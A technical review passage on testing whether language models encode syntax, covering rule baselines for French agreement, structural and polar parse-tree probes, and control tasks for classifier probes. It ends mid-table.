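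A rule's score depends on where a construction tends to occur. Nouns with a relative clause are more often objects than subjects, as in "Il aime les chats que Noûr a adoptés" ("He loves the cats that Noûr has adopted"). Other nouns can easily come before them, which probably explains why the rule "agree with the first noun" does worse on participle agreement than on subject-verb agreement, where the relevant noun is a subject and tends to come early.

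"Agree with the noun before *que*" is the best rule on both sets. Li and colleagues mentioned a similar rule in 2021 but left it out as too specific to this construction. The rule combines position with a function word and comes close to the grammatical analysis, in which the participle agrees with *que*, which takes its number from the noun it refers to. It works when that noun comes directly before *que*. It fails on phrases like "les propositions de la fédération qu'il a faites" ("the proposals of the federation that he has made"), where *que* (shortened to *qu'*) follows *fédération* but refers to *propositions*.

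This rule only looks for *que* and the noun before it, yet it scores slightly higher than the transformer on participles. The transformer's 94.6% is therefore no evidence that it finds the participle's object. The totals for subject-verb agreement are more convincing, because the same rule gets 8.4% wrong and the transformer only 1.1%. The transformer must therefore use something else in at least some of the sentences. Even the LSTM does somewhat better than the rule.

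### Sorting sentences by how many rules work

An overall score combines sentences where the rules work with sentences where they fail. In 2021, Li and colleagues therefore counted how many of their four rules gave the right answer for each participle sentence. All four work for "Les offres que les directeurs ont acceptées", because every word marked for number is plural. None works for "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées" ("The number of offers that the director has accepted"). Before the participle, the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number and most of the words marked for number are singular, but the participle is plural.

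The last two columns give the results when they shuffled the words before the participle into random order.

| Rules that work (of four) | Sentences | LSTM | Transformer | LSTM, shuffled | Transformer, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32,311 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 13,222 | 84.0% | 95.1% | 73.6% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 8,869 | 66.5% | 89.5% | 52.0% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 10,946 | 55.7% | 84.2% | 35.3% | 37.4% |
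| 0 | 3,149 | 34.9% | 74.1% | 30.2% | 32.6% |
| All | 68,497 | 80.8% | 93.5% | 69.0% | 70.4% |

In normal word order, the LSTM's accuracy falls to 34.9% on sentences where no rule works. Guessing would give 50%, so the misleading words must have led it to choose the wrong form on most of these sentences. The transformer still gets 74.1% right, and Li and colleagues concluded that it had learned some abstract generalisations.

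The transformer's 74.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four rules did not include "agree with the noun before *que*". In "Le nombre d'offres que le directeur a acceptées", that rule picks *offres* and gives the right answer. The 2023 study added it as a fifth rule and used the same 68,497 sentences. The original four rules all failed on 3,149 sentences, the hardest group from 2021, and all five failed on 987. The fifth rule must therefore have been right on the other 2,162, or 69% of that group. The transformer scored only a little higher.

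The sorting by five rules in the 2023 study closes this gap:

| Rules that work (of five) | Participle: sentences | LSTM | Transformer | Subject-verb: sentences | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32,149 | 95.3% | 99.2% | 14,708 | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 12,711 | 85.9% | 96.5% | 3,799 | 95.2% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 9,159 | 71.9% | 91.6% | 4,189 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 10,621 | 62.2% | 87.6% | 3,166 | 84.8% | 97.7% |
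| 1 | 2,870 | 37.4% | 77.9% | 1,451 | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| 0 | 987 | 40.2% | 76.1% | 269 | 74.7% | 94.1% |

A model that relied on any one of these rules, or on a majority vote among them, would score 0% in the bottom row. The transformer scores 76.1% on participles and 94.1% on subject-verb agreement. The LSTM scores below chance on participles but 74.7% on subject-verb agreement, so it too must do more than follow these rules on the second task.

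The bottom two rows also make it unlikely that the transformer mainly uses the noun before *que*. Exactly one rule works in 2,870 of the participle sentences, and in 2,162 of these (75%) it is "agree with the noun before *que*". A model that used only this rule would score 75% on this group and 0% on the next, but the transformer's accuracy only falls from 77.9% to 76.1%. The transformer does use the word *que* itself, since hiding it pushed accuracy on the hardest participles well below chance.

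These results can rule out only the rules that someone has tried. A fifth rule solved more than two thirds of the hardest group, which in 2021 had seemed to require an abstract analysis of the sentence. A sixth rule might also solve part of the group of 987.

### Shuffled, nonsensical and mirrored sentences

In 2021, Li and colleagues also shuffled the words in the test sentences, which destroys the syntax but keeps every word. The transformer's score dropped from 93.5% to 70.4% and the LSTM's from 80.8% to 69.0%, whereas a model that ignored word order would have scored the same. Both shuffled scores are close to the 70.0% for "agree with the majority", a rule that gives the same answer in any order. On the sentences where all four rules work, both models still got nearly 90% right after shuffling, so a high score on these easy sentences requires hardly any information about word order.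 On the hardest sentences, the transformer fell from 74.1% to 32.6%, which suggests that its success on the unshuffled versions depended on word order.

In about 1,600 of the sentences, only *que* and the auxiliary stand between the object and the participle, because the subject comes after the verb, as in "les offres qu'a acceptées le directeur". Both models did worse on these than on sentences with three or four words in between, which suggests that distance isn't the main problem. When the auxiliary had a different number from the participle, the transformer got 80% right and the LSTM only 41.9%, as we would expect if the LSTM often followed the last word marked for number.

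For the second check, Li and colleagues replaced each content word with a random one of the same category and number, so "the offers that the director has accepted" became "the omelettes that the professor has attached". For the third, they mirrored the sentences by changing the object, its adjectives and pronouns, and the participle from singular to plural or the reverse. The table gives the 2021 results, broken down by the correct form of the participle.

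| Version | LSTM: singular | LSTM: plural | LSTM: all | Transformer: singular | Transformer: plural | Transformer: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.4% | 51.6% | 80.8% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 93.5% |
| Nonsense words | 93.0% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 96.8% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| Mirrored | 90.6% | 43.5% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 75.8% | 81.3% |

Replacing content words with random ones made little difference overall, although the transformer lost five points on the hardest sentences (74.1% to 69.1%). In the 2023 study, the transformer lost less than one point on participles (94.6% to 93.9%) and 3.4 points on subject-verb agreement (98.9% to 95.5%), while the LSTM lost 5.0 and 7.3 points. The models were therefore not relying mainly on familiar combinations like "accept" and "offer". But this check doesn't test for the word-position rules. The random words have the same grammatical number and positions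 as the originals, and the function words stay, so each rule gives the same answer as before.

Mirroring lowered accuracy much more, and Li and colleagues write that they have no clear explanation. Part of the drop comes from the share of plurals rising from 35% to 65%. If the transformer had kept its original accuracy on singulars and on plurals, this shift alone would have lowered its overall accuracy to about 89%, but it fell to 81.3%.

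The rest of the drop may come from the other nouns in the sentence, which mirroring doesn't change. All four rules from 2021 work for "L'offre que le directeur a acceptée" ("The offer that the director has accepted"), where everything is singular. Only "agree with the first noun" works for the mirrored version, "Les offres que le directeur a acceptées". Mirroring therefore makes many easy sentences hard. If this explanation is right, the result is further evidence that both models rely on surface cues.

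### Difficulty and rarity

Both models do worse on plural participles than on singular ones, which complicates the sorting by difficulty because the hardest sentences are mostly plural. In the 2023 study, the participle was singular in 94% of the sentences that all five rules get right, but plural in 99% of those that none gets right. For subject-verb agreement, the figures were 91% singular and 96% plural. This is because most nouns are singular, so a rule that picks the wrong noun usually picks a singular one, which gives the wrong answer only if the correct form is plural.

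Singular verbs are also five to ten times as common as plural ones in written French, according to research that Li and colleagues cite. The falling scores in the tables could therefore reflect harder sentences, rarer verb forms, or both. In the 2023 study, the transformer got 99.2% of singular participles right and 86.2% of plural ones. The hardest group is almost entirely plural, so the transformer should have scored about 86% on it if only grammatical number mattered. It scored 76.1%, so rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. This is only a rough estimate, because plural sentences also tend to be harder.

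The imbalance is less of a problem for the claim that the transformer does more than follow the five rules, because a preference for the singular would lower its score on the hardest sentences. A model that always chose the singular when unsure would get almost all of them wrong.

Another shortcut, answering "plural" if any earlier noun is plural, is harder to exclude. It would get about 99% of the hardest participles right because the correct noun is plural in nearly all of them. Li and colleagues did not test this rule, and the group contains only about ten singular sentences on which it could fail. The rule does not depend on word order, but the transformer's accuracy on the hardest sentences of the 2021 study fell below chance after the words were shuffled. This is some evidence against the rule, though the model may have failed because shuffled text is unlike anything in its training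 data.

A better test would include as many singular sentences as plural ones at each level of difficulty. Li and colleagues also suggest changing how often singular and plural nouns occur in different constructions in the training text. Newer French test sets make some of this easier. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a collection of minimal pairs for Quebec French, includes participle agreement. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) tests agreement across relative clauses, using nouns listed in both singular and plural forms, such as *femme* and *femmes*, and grouped by frequency.

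## Do parse-tree probes mistake nearness for grammar?

An agreement test checks one link in a sentence, usually the one between a verb and its subject. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tried to recover the whole dependency tree from a model's vectors. Their probe scores well on ordinary text, but in later tests it often missed links between words only a few positions apart.

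### From distances to a tree

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef chops the onion", "chef" is one link from "chops" and two from "onion". The structural probe looks for a transformation of the model's vectors that reproduces these distances. For words *i* and *j* with vectors *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, it predicts the distance

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

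where *B* is a matrix of weights that turns the difference between the two vectors into a new, usually shorter list of numbers, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of their squares. Training changes only *B*. For a sentence of *n* words with true tree distances t(i, j), it minimises

(1/n²) Σ |t(i, j) − d(i, j)|

added up over all training sentences. The sum runs over every pair of words, including pairs without a direct link. Hewitt and Manning found that lists of 64 to 128 numbers were long enough.

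A small example shows how points in space can encode a tree. Give each of the four links in "The chef chops the onion" its own dimension, and start from the verb:

| Word | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| chops | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| the (before "chef") | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| onion | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| the (before "onion") | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The vectors for the two instances of "the" differ by (1, 1, −1, −1). The squares of these entries add up to 4, the number of links between the two words. For the other nine pairs, the squared distance also equals the number of links. Unsquared distances could not match the number of links in any tree where one word has three links, as "chef" does in "The chef with the knives chops the onion". The three linked words would each have to be at distance 1 from "chef" and at distance 2 from one another, which is impossible for three points.

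A real probe only approximates the tree distances. The last column below gives invented predictions for the same sentence:

| Pair | Links between them | Words apart | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the + onion | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| the + chef | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| chef + chops | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| chops + the (before "onion") | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| chops + onion | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| the (before "chef") + chops | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
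| chef + the (before "onion") | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| chef + onion | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| the + the | 4 | 3 | 3.1 |
| the (before "chef") + onion | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |

To get a tree from these numbers, we compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. We go through the pairs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless a path already connects the two words. Here the first four rows give four links, which connect all five words. We don't link "chops" and "onion" because a path through "the" already connects them. The resulting tree has three of the four true links, so its undirected unlabelled attachment score is 75%. This score ignores which word depends on which and the type of each link.

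### The score from linking neighbours

The tree in this example is a chain that links each word to the next. Anyone can draw it without knowing English, and it scores 75% because most of the true links join adjacent words. In the longer sentence "The chef with the knives chops the onion", the chain gets three of the seven links right, or 43%.

Hewitt and Manning used this chain as a baseline. They tested it on newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, together with probes on BERT, on ELMo (an LSTM-based model from 2018) and on several representations that should contain little or no grammar:

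| Source of the tree | True links recovered |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors before any context is added | 26.8% |
| Chain of neighbours | 48.9% |
| Weighted averages of those word vectors, with nearby words counting most | 51.7% |
| Untrained LSTM layer on top of those word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

Hewitt and Manning note that any model that encodes word positions should be able to match the chain, which links each word to the next. So only 33.6 of the 82.5 points scored by the probe on BERT-large should be credited to it. The untrained LSTM is a stronger baseline, and the gain over it is 22.7 points. Hewitt and Manning found that the untrained network's trees were mostly simple deviations from a chain.

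The chain's score also limits how much nearness can explain. About 49% of the links join adjacent words. Even if the BERT-large probe found all of these, it must have found about two thirds of the remaining links to reach 82.5%, and a probe that only linked neighbours would find none of those.

A blog post about the work, Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, showed four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The BERT-large probe kept the subject and verb close together in all four, but it made mistakes elsewhere, such as attaching "the" to a verb. The post left a full study of such sentences to future work.

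### Adding direction and type

"The chef chops the onion" and "The onion chops the chef" have the same unlabelled tree with the nouns swapped. In both, the verb is linked to each noun, so distances alone cannot show which noun is the subject. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced the polar probe, which also uses the direction of the line between two words.

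The polar probe uses a matrix *B* as before, but its training has a second goal. For each link, *B*(*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*) is an arrow from one word to the other. Training pushes arrows for links of the same type to point the same way and arrows for different types to stand at right angles. With *a* and *a*′ as the arrows of two links, it minimises the average of

(cos(a, a′) − s)²

where *s* is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they don't. It adds this term, multiplied by 10, to the structural probe's own training goal. The average arrow for each type then serves as a reference. To label a new link, the probe picks the type whose reference arrow lies closest to the same line, and whether the new arrow points with or against it shows which word depends on the other.

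The polar probe found as many links as the structural probe and was much better at identifying their types. At layer 16, it got the words, direction and type right for 70.2% of links in BERT-large, 60.6% in Mistral-7B and 62.9% in Llama-2-7B. Its score on Llama 2 was nearly twice the structural probe's. On an untrained network, the polar probe told link types apart no better than chance. In Hewitt and Manning's test, an untrained LSTM had been enough to find 59.8% of the links, so the type of a link seems much harder to guess from position than its existence.

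### Testing with controlled sentences

In ordinary text, a distant link is often also a deeply embedded one, in a long sentence with several nouns. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, separated these factors. They trained structural and polar probes on 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank, which draws on blogs, emails, reviews and similar sources. The vectors came from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, models released between 2018 and 2023. They then tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences, built on these patterns:

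| Pattern | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Distance from subject to verb |
| Phrases after the subject | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Distance and number of intervening nouns |
| Clauses in the middle | The mouse that the cat chases moves | Distance for the outer verb, depth for the inner one |
| Clauses at the end | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, with each subject next to its verb |

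The main measure was how often the probe's tree contained the link between a subject and its verb.

The adverb sentences give the clearest evidence about distance because they contain only one noun and the subject's place in the tree stays the same. When the subject and verb were three words apart, accuracy was already about 0.4 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the polar probe relies less on surface cues because it has to predict the type of each link, but they didn't test this.

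A drop with distance does not by itself show that a probe mistakes nearness for grammar. Long links might be harder to find for other reasons. The errors on sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves" are more revealing. The correct tree is:

```
moves
└── mouse
    ├── the
    └── cat
        ├── by
        └── the
```

The polar probe tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. "Cat" is next to "moves" but has no direct link to it in the correct tree. A spanning tree cannot contain a loop, so linking both nouns to the verb also rules out the true link between "mouse" and "cat". Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that the probe often missed the link between "by" and "cat". If "by" attached to "mouse" instead, the tree would have three of its five links right, compared with two for a tree that simply links each word to the next.

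This wrong tree still links "mouse" and "moves", so a test that checked only whether the subject and verb were linked would count it as a success.

BERT-large made this mistake somewhat less often. One likely reason is that it processes text in both directions, so its vector for "mouse" can reflect the verb that comes later. Llama 2 and Mistral compute the vector for "mouse" before they process "moves".

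The number of the intervening noun also mattered. The polar probe did worse when both nouns had the same number, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when they differed, as in "The mouse by the cats moves". Agreement tests show the reverse, with more errors when the intervening noun has the wrong number. In a probing test, however, the verb is already in the sentence, and its singular form rules out "cats". This is good evidence that the probe uses number as well as nearness. The probe also made more errors when the verb had the wrong form, as in "The mouse by the cat move".

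### Depth and predictability

Depth lowered accuracy even when distance stayed the same. In "The mouse that the cat chases moves", the inner subject "cat" is right next to its verb. Adding another clause around such a pair keeps the two words adjacent but puts them deeper in the tree, and the probes found the link less often. In sentences with clauses at the end, accuracy also fell with depth, although it was higher for the last clause than for the ones in the middle.

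Distance affected accuracy more than depth did where the two had opposite effects. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" is the most deeply embedded subject and stands next to its verb, while "mouse" is at the top of the tree and nine words from its verb. The probes were more accurate on the inner links than on the outer ones. On the natural sentences, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict which true links the polar probe would find, and distance and depth were again the most useful information.

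Probe accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were, as measured by surprisal, −log p(word | earlier words), which is high for an unexpected word. In the controlled sentences, accuracy rose slightly when the verb was more surprising and fell slightly when the subject was. So the probes do not seem to rely on the model having expected each word, but they could still use pairs of words that often occur together, which surprisal doesn't measure. Nonsense words test for this more directly, and *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) found that tree probes did not generalize well to them.

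The probes did better than two simple alternatives. One used only the number of words between each pair, with a little random noise, and scored far lower. The other built a tree from the model's raw vectors without training any *B*, and the probes beat it in most conditions. However, the raw vectors were about as accurate as the probes at a depth of ten links in the natural sentences, and on the innermost subject and verb in sentences with clauses in the middle. Diego-Simón and colleagues attribute the second result to the two words being adjacent. A correct link between adjacent words is therefore weak evidence for the probe.

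### Why the average looks better

The usual score counts every link in a test set equally, so common types of link dominate it. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, broke the score down by type on the Penn Treebank. Their counts show how little the long links weigh:

| Link | Share of test links | About 90% of these links span at most |
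|---|---|---|
| Noun and article ("the onion") | 9.6% | 3 words |
| Noun and noun ("onion soup") | 9.2% | 2 words |
| Noun and adjective ("red onion") | 7.4% | 2 words |
| Verb and subject | 8.4% | 7 words |
| Words joined by "and" or "or" | 2.9% | 13 words |
| Verb and clausal object ("I think he needs cookies") | 2.1% | 17 words |
| Verb and adverbial clause ("... burned because I forgot them") | 0.8% | 17 words |

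If a probe missed every link to a clausal object or an adverbial clause, its total score would fall by at most 2.9 points. These links connect the clauses of complex sentences, but a researcher who saw only the total could easily overlook the failure. Even subjects make up only 8.4% of the links, and in ordinary text many of them are right next to their verbs.

With an average of 82.5% of links correct, most sentences could still contain errors. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, so about three would be wrong at that rate.

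Vigneaux and colleagues trained structural probes on BERT, GPT-2, DeBERTa-v3, ModernBERT and GPT-J, the largest at 6 billion parameters. In all five models, accuracy dropped steeply over the first few words of distance between linked words and then stayed almost flat. Rarity cannot explain the low scores on long links, because links to adverbial clauses were about as common in the data as links between passive verbs and their auxiliaries ("*was* chopped"), which had some of the highest scores.

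Factors other than distance also affected the scores. Links to clausal objects scored in the middle range, although many are as long as links to adverbial clauses, which scored worst. Across 42 types of link, three quantities together accounted for 74% of the differences in BERT's scores: the typical distance, its spread, and the variety of words that can be the head, the word on which the other depends. Probes did worse on types with more varied heads, which suggests that they rely partly on particular groups of words rather than treating each type of link as one general relation.

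### Evidence that probes read more than nearness

If a probe measured only nearness, two adjacent words would always come out equally close. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested this with structural probes on 13 newer models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used 1,000 sets of questions like these:

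- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"

In all three sentences, the tree has one link between the second subject ("him" or "he") and its verb, and in the first two the words are adjacent. Yet in most layers of every model, the probe placed "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". It placed "him" and "eat" furthest apart in the question with "to". The intervening "to" could explain that greater distance, but nearness cannot explain the difference between the two adjacent pairs.

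"He ate" and "him eat" also differ in their word forms, so the probe might have responded to those. To check, Chen and Chin left the question unchanged and replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb, for example swapping the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". In 10 of the 13 models, swaps in both directions changed the distance between the second subject and its verb as predicted. Chen and Chin suggest, as one possible explanation, that this reflects phases, which are units of clause structure in Noam Chomsky's later theory of grammar. At the least, the probe distances in most of these models reflect what kind of clause the words are in.

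The effect is small, though, with distances usually changing by 0.1 to 0.3, compared with typical values of 2 to 3. A probe could respond to clause type this way and still wrongly attach a verb to the noun next to it. Chen and Chin measured distances between chosen pairs of words and did not test whether the spanning trees were correct.

It is also unclear how much of the error comes from the probes and how much from the language models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias *B* towards short distances. A linear probe would also distort the tree if a model stored it in a nonlinear form, and the model may not represent some links well. The errors probably come at least partly from the probe, since BERT does well on agreement tests even with several attractors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues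 (2025) likewise found that syntactic probing scores do not explain how well models do on targeted tests of grammar. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on controlled sentences with more long and deeply embedded links. If accuracy then rose on new sentences of other kinds, with the language model unchanged, its vectors must already have contained the missing links.

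## Can a probe read the answer off neighbouring words?

Neighbouring words can inflate a probe's score because a word's vector contains information about the words around it. Researchers often give a probe one vector at a time, assuming that this prevents it from using the rest of the sentence. If the probe then identifies "onion" as a noun, the model seems to represent that category already. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, dispute this inference. If the vector for "onion" also encodes that the previous word is "the", the probe can label "onion" a noun even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a category.

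### What one vector reveals about the words around it

Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a probe to predict, from one word's vector, the word one, two or three places to its left or right. The task comes from *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), which applied it to LSTMs. Kunz and Kuhlmann used probes with a single hidden layer of 64 units, 43,124 training examples from the English Web Treebank, and 8,282 candidate words.

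| Word to name | BERT, best layer | ELMo, first LSTM layer | ELMo, before context is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 84.8% | 81.5% | 85.0% |
| Next word | 62.3% | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| Two places away | 24.2% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| Three places away | 14.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

The last column is above zero because some words predict their neighbours ("of" often comes before "the"). BERT's layer 0, before any attention, gave 6% to 12%. The first row is a rough upper limit for the probe, and BERT's 62.3% is nearly three quarters of it. Kunz and Kuhlmann regard the figures as conservative because a probe that answers "chop" instead of "chops" gets no credit, though for many grammatical tasks "chop" would be almost as useful.

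Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested whether a word's vector encodes its neighbours' properties as well as their identity. They generated sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained classifiers on the vector of one word to predict, for example, whether the subject was singular or plural. The verbs in this test were in the past tense, so only the subject showed its number. The classifiers could predict it from BERT's vector for any of the five words, often almost perfectly, even with extra words in between ("The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge"). Identifying the subject from a list of 30 was harder. Klafka and Ettinger infer that the vectors encode general features of other words more strongly than the words' identities, although picking one of 30 is harder than picking one of two.

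In the same study, vectors from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 model, revealed nothing about later words. GPT, Llama and Mistral all process text from left to right, so a probe on these models has no direct access to the next word. In ordinary text the probe may still guess it well, because the models are trained to predict it. The previous word is fully available, and before a noun it is often "the".

### The context-only hypothesis

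Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis says that the probe learns its task using only the identity of the neighbouring words. They treat it like a null hypothesis in statistics, so anyone who claims to have found grammatical structure in a vector should first be able to reject it.

Part-of-speech labels show how far neighbours can take a probe. "Chops" can be a verb or a noun:

| Previous word | Word | Next word | Label |
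|---|---|---|---|
| chef | chops | the | verb |
| the | chops | (end of sentence) | noun |

A probe could learn to answer "noun" if "the" comes before "chops", and "verb" if "the" only comes after it. To detect this, we need pairs of sentences in which a word has the same neighbours but different labels. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb (old people are the crew). In "The old man the waiter thanked sat down", it is a noun. The two words before "man" and the one after it are the same in both. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, so a probe that uses this rule will hardly ever lose accuracy because of it on a dataset drawn from a treebank.

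The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why several studies found that probes identify parts of speech best from a model's lower layers and relations between words best from the middle layers. The layers might differ only in which neighbouring words they store most clearly, since parts of speech depend mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, while relations depend on a wider context. Accuracy at identifying neighbouring words follows a similar pattern. In BERT, the probe identified the previous word best at layer 2, the next word at layer 3, and words two or three places away at layers 5 and 6. Some researchers had instead concluded from the earlier studies that models analyse a sentence in stages, as older language software did. Kunz and Kuhlmann offer their explanation as a possibility and did not test it.

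### Random labels

The control tasks mentioned earlier come from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They wanted to know how much of a score comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Chops" might always be a preposition, for instance. The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so the probe has to learn them word by word. On ELMo's first LSTM layer, the accuracies and the resulting selectivity (real minus random) were:

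| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the probe could have memorized most of the tags. The extra capacity also led to mistakes in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the large probe often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun although the treebank labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined the plural ending with the signs of a name, which the linear probe was less able to do.

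Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied one to part-of-speech tagging. Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline in their 2026 review and write that high selectivity indicates that the vectors genuinely encode the property. But a probe that relied on neighbouring words would also have high selectivity, as would one that relied on word position, because these cues help with the real labels and not with the random ones.

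*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure for a different reason. It obtained the labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper had found it the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a score on random labels is due to the probe alone.

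Hewitt and Liang's second control task shows that a probe can easily learn a rule such as "attach to the first word". The real task was to find the word that each word depends on, using the vectors of the whole sentence. The control version randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer followed these rules 93.0% of the time, slightly more often than it found the true answer in the real task (92.3%). It could do this only if the vectors showed which words were first and last.

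A control task can also target position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such controls in a study of reasoning rather than grammar, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predicted whether an internal state from the model's written reasoning would work when transplanted, and earlier states worked more often. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which kept position as informative as before but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they must have used more than position.

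The same design would work for neighbouring words. A researcher could group occurrences of "chops" that share the same preceding and following words, then shuffle the part-of-speech labels within each group. A probe would need information from beyond the adjacent words to do better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Most groups would probably contain only one label, so shuffling would change nothing, and this would itself show how well the neighbouring words predict the label.

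### Vectors without context, and untrained networks

Another common baseline is the word's vector before the model adds any context, which in BERT is layer 0. If a probe does better on the sixth layer than on layer 0, context helped, but the comparison cannot show whether the probe used grammar or only information about the neighbouring words. Kunz and Kuhlmann make the same objection to baselines that give each word a random vector and so test only how well the probe memorises.

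A random encoder, which has the same architecture as the tested model but untrained weights, is a stronger baseline. It mixes the vectors of different words, so its output for one word can contain information about neighbouring words but no learned grammar. Hewitt and Manning used an untrained LSTM layer as a baseline of this kind.

Zhang and Bowman compared untrained, randomly initialised LSTMs with LSTMs trained on several tasks, including translation and predicting words. They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, which are much more detailed labels. A supertag can specify that a verb takes a subject on its left and an object on its right. Their data had 1,327 different supertags. The table gives results for the first layer of the untrained LSTM and the better layer of their largest bidirectional language model, with the probe trained on all of its training data and on 1% of it.

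| Source of the label | Parts of speech, all data | Parts of speech, 1% | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Trained language model | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the untrained network was only three points behind the trained one on parts of speech. On supertags, it made almost two thirds of the trained network's gain over guessing the most common label. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their labels, which requires many examples. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than guessing the most common label on both tasks, which fits this explanation.

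They then tested how well neighbouring words could be identified from each network's vectors. The untrained LSTMs did better than all the trained ones. This is the best evidence against the context-only hypothesis. If probes used only the neighbours' identity, they should label words more accurately from the untrained LSTMs' vectors, but they were less accurate.

Kunz and Kuhlmann reply that trained vectors might still hold the context in a more useful form, or hold different parts of it. This is more plausible because Zhang and Bowman had the probe predict only words that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in the newspaper text, about 1,000 distinct words. The text has roughly a million words, so "the", "of" and "to" are much too frequent to be included. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the trained networks lost information about ordinary nouns and verbs but kept it for function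 words, which are the most useful neighbours for guessing a label.

In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear probe also did well on an untrained network, identifying parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity with ELMo. But selectivity only reflects reliance on the word itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much each probe used the neighbouring words.

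### Words that the probe has seen before

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the fault lies largely with the test data. In 17 probing datasets for ten tasks, they counted the test items that also occur in the training data with only one label. A probe can get such items right just by recognising the word. These items made up 89.7% of the part-of-speech test data from the English Web Treebank.

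Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items and retested probes on trained and untrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the untrained encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy than the trained ones, usually more than twice as large. The table gives results for linear probes on BERT. The scores for the full test sets are calculated from the losses they report.

| Task (English Web Treebank) | Items removed | Trained BERT: full test | Trained BERT: rest | Untrained BERT: full test | Untrained BERT: rest |
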